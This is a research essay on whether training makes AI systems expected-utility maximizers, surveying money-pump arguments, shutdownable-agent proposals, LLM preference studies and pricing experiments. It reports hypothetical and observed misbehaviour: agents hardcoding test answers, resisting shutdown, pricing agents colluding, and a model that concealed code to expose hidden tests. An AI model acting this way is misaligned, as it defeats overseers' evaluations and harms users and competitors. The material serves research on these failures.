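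These theorems support the half of the case for expected-utility maximization that concerns beliefs. They provide little support for the half about preferences, because the user supplies each goal and the researchers assume that the agent is good at achieving it. An agent could be excellent at achieving every goal it receives without having a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues also note that they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan.

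### Who runs the money pump?

The exploitation argument is supposed to cover preferences too. This requires that every departure from expected-utility maximization exposes an agent to a sure loss, that training removes agents that can be exploited this way, and that "it maximizes expected utility" is a useful prediction about an AI system. All three claims are doubtful, though a weaker version of each may be right.

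Some departures from expected-utility theory don't lead to a sure loss. The theory assumes *continuity*, which implies that any bad outcome becomes an acceptable risk if its probability is small enough. Suppose an AI would pay one cent to avoid any chance of a nuclear accident, even a chance of one in a trillion trillion. This violates continuity, but nobody can exploit it to take the AI's money for nothing, because each cent buys some safety. A defender of the argument can drop continuity and keep the other axioms. The remaining theory still describes an orderly agent, but that agent may treat some goals as infinitely more important than others.

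Training may not remove the weaknesses that do lead to a sure loss, because the loss only happens if there is a van dealer who knows what the AI prefers and has vans to sell. A dishonest dealer could more easily lie about a van's mileage, which would work equally well on an expected-utility maximizer. Strong competition doesn't always remove circular preferences either. If a company's three directors vote on where to open a shop, majorities can prefer the north of town to the south, the south to the east, and the east to the north, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Many successful companies still decide by majority vote.

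Making an agent consistent also takes resources. *Math for AI safety* calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 50 steps has 10^50 sequences of actions to compare. A developer may get more reward per dollar by training the system to recognize fraud than by removing its last inconsistencies. A more defensible claim is that training makes a system approximately consistent in situations where inconsistency is common and substantially reduces reward.

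The training environment determines which situations are common and which hurt performance. A system that learns to write software by passing tests never meets a van dealer, so its preferences about vans could stay circular forever. But if it prefers a file with tabs to one with spaces, and a minute later prefers spaces to tabs, it may keep reformatting the file until it runs out of time and fails the test. Training then weakens the habit. Training can therefore remove cycles that a system runs through by itself, while leaving those that require someone else to offer a trade.

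Developers could also train models to avoid exploitation. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes evaluating and training models with tests derived from the classical theorems. One test looks for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Each bet pays $1 if it wins, and only one can win, so the model loses 10 cents. Another test checks whether the model's purchases at different prices fit any utility function. Penalizing failures would create the pressure that the exploitation argument assumes. But the first test checks only whether beliefs are consistent, so a model could pass it by putting the chance of rain at 1% and the chance of no rain at 99% every day, even in a place where it often rains.

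Finally, any behavior maximizes some utility function. An observer could explain the van swaps by supposing that the AI values having a white van on Tuesday, a blue one on Wednesday and a red one on Thursday. The prediction becomes useful only if we restrict what the utility can depend on, for example by assuming that the AI cares about the company's money and not about the color of its vans. That assumption may be reasonable for a particular system, but we have to justify it by studying how developers trained the system, because it doesn't follow from the exploitation argument.

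### Constraints that training can protect

If developers choose the reward, they can reward behavior that departs from expected-utility maximization. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, such as a duty not to kill that no amount of good can outweigh. Almost every action carries some risk of death, so the proposed systems would round small expected violations to zero and then choose the action with the best expected outcome.

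This rounding can produce inconsistent choices. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill Amber, but not firing would lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing would only frighten her, and not firing would harm nobody. The 1% risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie should fire to protect the others. But if he knew the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid firing, and if he knew an empty one was next, he would have no reason to fire. So he should fire now, even though he knows he would refuse if he learned whether the next chamber was loaded.

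Barrington denies that this makes Ronnie irrational, because someone with an absolute duty doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes. He also argues that training need not remove the constraint. One method penalizes the risk itself. Suppose a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training would reward the system when the patient recovers, whereas Barrington would penalize it for prescribing the drug even if the patient recovered. The other method uses two modules, one that proposes actions and another that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. The first module gains nothing from proposing actions that the second will reject.

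Barrington seems right that there is no general pressure toward maximizing the value of outcomes. In his training environments, a system that breaks its duty to get a better outcome loses reward. But the duty holds only in situations where the penalty or the veto works. The proposing module also gains from finding harmful actions that the vetoing module misses, much as the Go adversaries gained from finding positions that KataGo misjudged. Barrington acknowledges that a system with duties will look for loopholes in them, so developers would have to specify the duties precisely.

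### Training an agent to lack a preference

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to depart from the classical axioms in a different way, so that people can always shut them down. These agents have preferences between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time, but not between those in which they run for different lengths of time. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

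Ordinary training tends not to produce random choices, because when an agent can see everything relevant to its reward, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. Thornley therefore gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length, and hides its earlier choices from it. An agent that always chose a long run would keep losing reward, and it can't alternate on purpose because it doesn't know what it chose last time, so its best policy is to randomize. Thornley and his coauthors found that this worked well in simple agents.

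In Thornley's example of how such an agent might treat shutdown, it wants only to make paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a late shutdown more likely:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

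An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it could run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. Thornley proves that agents behave this way if they have no preferences between different lengths and never give anything up to make one option more likely than another when they have no preference between the two.

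He expects training to make agents meet that second condition, and his reason is itself a selection argument. If a user doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee a robot brings, a robot that bribes the barista to get the one on the right wastes the user's money, so training will discourage the bribe.

An agent that lacks some preferences may still be open to exploitation. Suppose it is due for a long run in which it will make two paperclips, and someone offers to swap this for a short run. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then swap the short run for a long run in which it will make only one paperclip, which is worse than what it started with. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that the agent would fill in the missing preferences to prevent such losses. Thornley replies that it could instead stick to a plan, such as refusing any run worse than one it has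 already given up.

Thornley's training environment contains no such trader, so nothing in it would teach the agent to plan in this way or to fill in its preferences. If developers added one, training would penalize the loss, but the agent could avoid it by making either change, and the penalty alone doesn't determine which one it learns. His agent would be close to an expected-utility maximizer in most respects. Given a few more conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

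### Different motives, same reward

Even if training produces a system that gets as much reward as possible, the system's motives can still vary. The *behavioral selection model*, which some AI safety researchers use to predict those motives, starts with a chain of causes:

action → result of the task → reward → influence after training → long-term power

When an action is rewarded, training gives the pattern of thinking behind it more influence over the finished system. This model therefore predicts that training favors patterns whose actions cause them to be reinforced. Such a pattern may aim at any step in the causal chain from its actions to that reinforcement.

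Suppose a system has to repair a billing program, and automatic tests check it against ten invoices. The quickest way to pass is to write the ten correct totals directly into the program. Three quite different systems might do this:

- One wants reward and knows that passing the tests brings it.
- Another wants to control a lot of money someday, and expects training to change its goal if it scores badly.
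- The last has a collection of habits that worked in training, one of which is to copy expected answers into programs.

All three systems get full marks, and they would act alike in any training task where this strategy works. They may behave very differently if a company later gives them access to its accounts. The reward-seeker might try to make its work look successful. The system with the long-term goal might move money if it expected not to get caught. The third system would probably keep copying answers into programs. The first two pursue a goal and might resemble expected-utility maximizers, but the third need not have any overall goal.

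When these systems earn equal reward, training does not favor one over another, so the outcome depends on how common each was at the start. For a language model, that is largely set by *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. On one view, pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more likely than others. If this is right, training selects mostly among humanlike characters, and few people behave like expected-utility maximizers.

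A toy model from 2026 explores when reward-seeking could nevertheless spread from a small start. In a simple version, a system faces N tasks. With probability p it thinks about how to get reward, and then succeeds with probability a. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the task, which succeed with probability b. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). If training follows the slope of the total reward, and what the system learns about reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks while habits don't carry over at all, then:

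- the log-odds of reward-seeking grow at the rate N × p(1 − p)(a − b);
- the log-odds that a habit succeeds grow at the rate (1 − p) × b(1 − b).

Reward-seeking spreads slowly at first because the system rarely seeks reward, and meanwhile the habits improve. Suppose *a* is fixed at 80%, *b* starts at 30%, and the system starts out seeking reward in 1% of its attempts. Then there must be at least about 45 tasks for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the habits catch up. If the system starts at 0.1%, there must be about 440. Training on more varied tasks favors reward-seeking because it helps with every task, while each habit helps with only one.

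The same reasoning applies to any way of thinking that helps across many tasks, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. A reward-seeker has an advantage over an honest system if the tests reward copied answers, but it may have none if they detect copying. The toy model also assumes that every attempt either seeks reward or doesn't, and we would need experiments to find out whether real training works this way.

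One proponent of the behavioral selection model has since stressed that it leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI system's motives. A system that thinks about its own goals could change them in ways that training never rewarded. This makes Omohundro's original mechanism, in which the system removes its own inconsistencies, relevant again. But as Thornley's example shows, a system that notices a possible loss can often prevent it without becoming an expected-utility maximizer.

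### The five questions applied to training

Training can strengthen only behavior that a system sometimes produces. No network can compare every possible plan, so training cannot strengthen exact expected-utility maximization. A network may sometimes approximate it, but in the toy model, worse ways of thinking that improve faster can outcompete a useful one that starts out rare.

Training selects for reward, while a money pump takes away what the agent itself values. An AI might have circular preferences about the wording of its private notes and lose no reward, because nobody grades the notes. Training can also penalize a perfectly consistent system for wanting the wrong things. The exploitation argument works best when reward depends on a resource the system can waste, such as money or time.

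Gains carry over from one round of training to the next because they are stored in the network's parameters. In this respect, training resembles Nelson and Winter's routines more than Friedman's "random chance." But the parameters preserve whatever produced the rewarded behavior, which could be a goal or a collection of habits. After training ends, a system relying on habits may do badly in a new situation, with nothing to correct it.

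The most rewarded behavior can also change as systems improve. Once developers notice that a system is copying answers into programs, they can write tests that catch it, and the most rewarded strategy becomes either honest work or better-hidden cheating. If many AI systems trade with one another, some may learn to exploit the others' inconsistencies. Most training today has no such exploiters, so training in this kind of market would put much more pressure on systems to be consistent.

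How quickly this pressure works depends on how often an inconsistency reduces the system's reward. Suppose a money pump appears in one training episode in 10,000 and eliminates all of that episode's reward. Removing the weakness would raise average reward by only 0.01%, so almost any other improvement would matter more. Developers may stop training long before the weakness disappears, and a trader could then exploit the weakness in the finished system every day.

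## What tests of trained models show

Selection theorems and the behavioral selection model predict what a training process will produce. Researchers can also test the trained models. Some of these tests measure consistency, which is not the same as optimality. Tom, who always bet as if half of all months were wet, was perfectly consistent and still lost nearly all his money.

### Fitting one ranking to many choices

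In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. In each question, they gave a model two outcomes and required it to answer "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times in each order, because models don't always give the same answer.

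They then assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the numbers that best fit the answers. The fitted probability that a model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 76% of the time.

More capable models fit this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one among the red, white and blue vans, compared with 25% if a model chose at random between the options in each pair. More capable models also valued a lottery closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more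 than 60% of the time.

These findings of consistency are evidence against the view that language models have only unrelated opinions, but they don't show that training removed inconsistencies because they led to worse results. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the models' pretraining text. Most people who write about kayaks and asteroid impacts would prefer a kayak to an impact, so a model could learn a fairly consistent ranking by imitating them.

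One source of doubt is that the order of the options can affect a model's answer. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They show that averaging greatly improves the fit, and compare the habit to a person who always picks the first option when she doesn't care. Averaging seems a reasonable way to measure preferences, but it hides the effect of order, which matters in use. A customer sees the options in only one order, and a seller who knows the model's habit can choose that order.

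The wording of the questions also matters, though the rankings that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave changed little when the researchers translated the questions, relabeled the options or rephrased the request. The sizes of the fitted utilities are less reliable. One headline result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic ran similar tests but stated that the people in the option not chosen would die, the models' preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. The original question may have seemed to be about which piece of news was better, rather than whom to save. A forced choice also gives a model no way to reject the question.

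### One ranking or several

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model with one fixed ranking may still choose differently on different occasions because it makes errors. These errors should follow a pattern. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and every item is equally prone to error, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than A and B or B and C.

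*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this stronger condition on seven open models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Violations were too large and frequent for one ranking with equal noise to explain, even when the researchers fixed the wording and the order of the options. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

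One proposal is that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each choice. This can produce cycles. A model that picked one of the three directors' rankings at random for each question would show the same cycle as their vote on where to open a shop, with each preference appearing two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of about five rankings, while describing Gemma 4 31B's took only one. On jokes, describing Gemma 4 31B's choices took about three.

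This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less than it first appears to. If the model in the example picked A over C only 70% of the time, it would violate the stronger condition without forming a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues' formula also allows such violations, because it lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Their outcomes differ enormously in value, so cycles should be rarer among them than among 50 jokes.

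I hesitate to accept Chawla and colleagues' suggestion that the several rankings are several sets of values, because explaining some models' answers about which city has more people also took several rankings, and values play no part in that question. Those models may just rely on different clues for different cities.

### Preferences that don't motivate

An agent that maximizes expected utility should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, if better work makes that outcome more likely. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first repeated the utility-fitting procedure with seven newer models, on outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Some of these choices may have been easy to predict, because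 many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved and a model only had to prefer more lives to fewer.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In half the prompts the outcome was one the model had ranked highly, and in the other half it was one the model had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which compared the results:

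| Comparison | How often the first won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the models could have written better or worse and that the judges would have noticed. The result for harmful outcomes also shows that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

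Consistent answers about outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a model pursues those outcomes. But the experiment doesn't rule out goals that would appear in other settings. A model may not treat the sponsor as real, or it may have learned to write equally well for users whatever the prize. The judges were also language models, which may miss differences that a human editor would see.

### Systematic and random errors

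A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is systematic in this sense, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

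They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For classification and software tasks, they used versions of the formula suited to probabilities and test results. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Even among attempts at the same question, errors were more incoherent when the reasoning was longer, although accuracy was similar.

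Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks came closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random.

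Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 90 to 5 and variance falls from 10 to 5, total error falls from 100 to 10, but error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. Long reasoning may also be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but one.

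These results do not necessarily contradict the consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers before fitting utilities. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged the probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts. A model can therefore have a stable ranking on average and still act erratically on any one attempt. The tasks also differ in length. Choosing "A" or "B" takes one step, while repairing software takes many, so errors can build up.

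Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks can't fully support this, because each had a well-defined target that matched what the researchers wanted. The researchers acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias from that mistake could dominate as models improve. Bias on these tasks is also poor evidence of a wrong goal, since a model may give the same wrong answer to a physics question every time because it doesn't know the physics.

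### Choosing between risky investments

Economists can test consistency more strictly by controlling every feature of the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of investments described only by expected return and standard deviation. One menu offered a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, or a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation.

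A choice like this reveals an attitude to risk. Suppose an investor's utility is the expected return minus k times the variance. The second investment adds 0.07 to the return and 0.03 to the variance, so she prefers the first only if k is above 0.07/0.03, or about 2.3. By varying the investments on offer, the researchers could estimate how risk-averse each model was. All twelve were risk-averse, but the degree differed between developers.

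The models almost always rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk, and they ranked investments transitively. But irrelevant changes could affect how strongly a model favored an investment, such as moving it to another position on the menu or adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. A model that chooses one investment twice as often as another should still do so after the third is added. The ranking usually stayed the same, so these changes mattered mainly when a model was nearly indifferent.

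An animal can learn something about future food from an extra option, but here the extra option adds no useful information because the menu already includes everything relevant about each investment. However, the tests cover only quick choices, because the models had to answer with a single symbol. Dominated options are also much easier to spot when there are two numbers to compare than in the large games that concerned Hofbauer and Sandholm.

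*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a failure in a different task, using a person's description of her tastes to estimate how she would value things. If a model estimates that she values an aisle seat $20 more than a window seat, and a window seat $30 more than a middle seat, it should also estimate that she values the aisle seat $50 more than the middle seat. In six models, no single set of dollar values could reproduce the average judgments. A model can thus rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another.

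These results don't show that a model's choices are best for its user. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show a chosen level of risk aversion with high precision, so a developer can make a model that is consistently too risk-averse, or not risk-averse enough, for a given investor.

### Playing against others

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Elif Akata and colleagues, offers some evidence about equilibrium. GPT-4 did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it kept defecting after its partner had defected once. It did worse in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, and took turns only when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

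Chanwoo Park and colleagues measured regret directly in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024). Language models often had low regret, but in some simple cases GPT-4's average regret did not shrink over time, so its play is not guaranteed to approach even a coarse correlated equilibrium. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Pricing experiments show learners settling on something other than the equilibrium of a single round. Suppose the two bakeries that feared a price war each earn $100 a day if both charge $4 a loaf and $50 if both charge $3. If only one charges $3, it earns $180 and the other earns $20. Charging $4 is strictly dominated on any single day, so both should charge $3. But if a price cut starts a permanent price war, a bakery with discount factor β does better to keep its price at $4 when

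100/(1 − β) ≥ 180 + 50β/(1 − β),

which holds if β is at least about 0.62. Two patient bakeries can therefore keep prices high in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, without ever speaking to each other.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning programs can learn to do something similar. The programs set prices in a simulated market, saw the previous round's prices, and ended up charging well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The retaliation matters because a program that had never properly tried a lower price might also stay at a high one, like the robot that never went right at the fork.

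No-regret learners would behave differently in the bakery example. A bakery that charged $4 every day would have $80 of regret a day, because regret is calculated without counting the price war that a cut would have started. Learners that reduced this regret to zero would end up charging $3 and earning half as much, just as they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts two practical objections to the Q-learning results: the programs often need very long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid the first problem because they start with some knowledge of prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions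 affected how high prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market by specializing, without communicating.

The firms in such experiments are usually much more alike than real competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that real firms use different models, instructions and information, and examines whether high prices survive these differences. The bakery example suggests one reason prices might fall. If one bakery's discount factor is only 0.5, it gains by cutting its price however patient its rival is. But two bakeries with factors of 0.7 and 0.9 still meet the condition, so differences don't always restore competition.

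### Three scores for one model

The owner of a pricing agent wants the profit it is scored on, but in other tasks a model's score may not match what people meant it to measure. A clear example comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's *50% time horizon* for a model is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

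The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of the three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated as a robust measure of what it can do. Counting these attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets past the tests, which is a real ability but not the one METR set out to measure.

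The behavior is the same in every row, so whether it looks close to optimal depends on the criterion. The model did extremely well by the score that the tests would record automatically, but its horizon was at most about a twenty-fourth as long when judged on solving the tasks as intended. The cheating repeatedly pushed in one direction, towards a higher score, and Hägele and colleagues' tasks left out this kind of error.

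Training may have rewarded GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating, as in the earlier example of a system that copies expected answers into a billing program. METR's evaluation is consistent with this but can't establish it, because METR tested the finished model and did not observe which actions its training had reinforced. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR reports changing none of its conclusions as a result.
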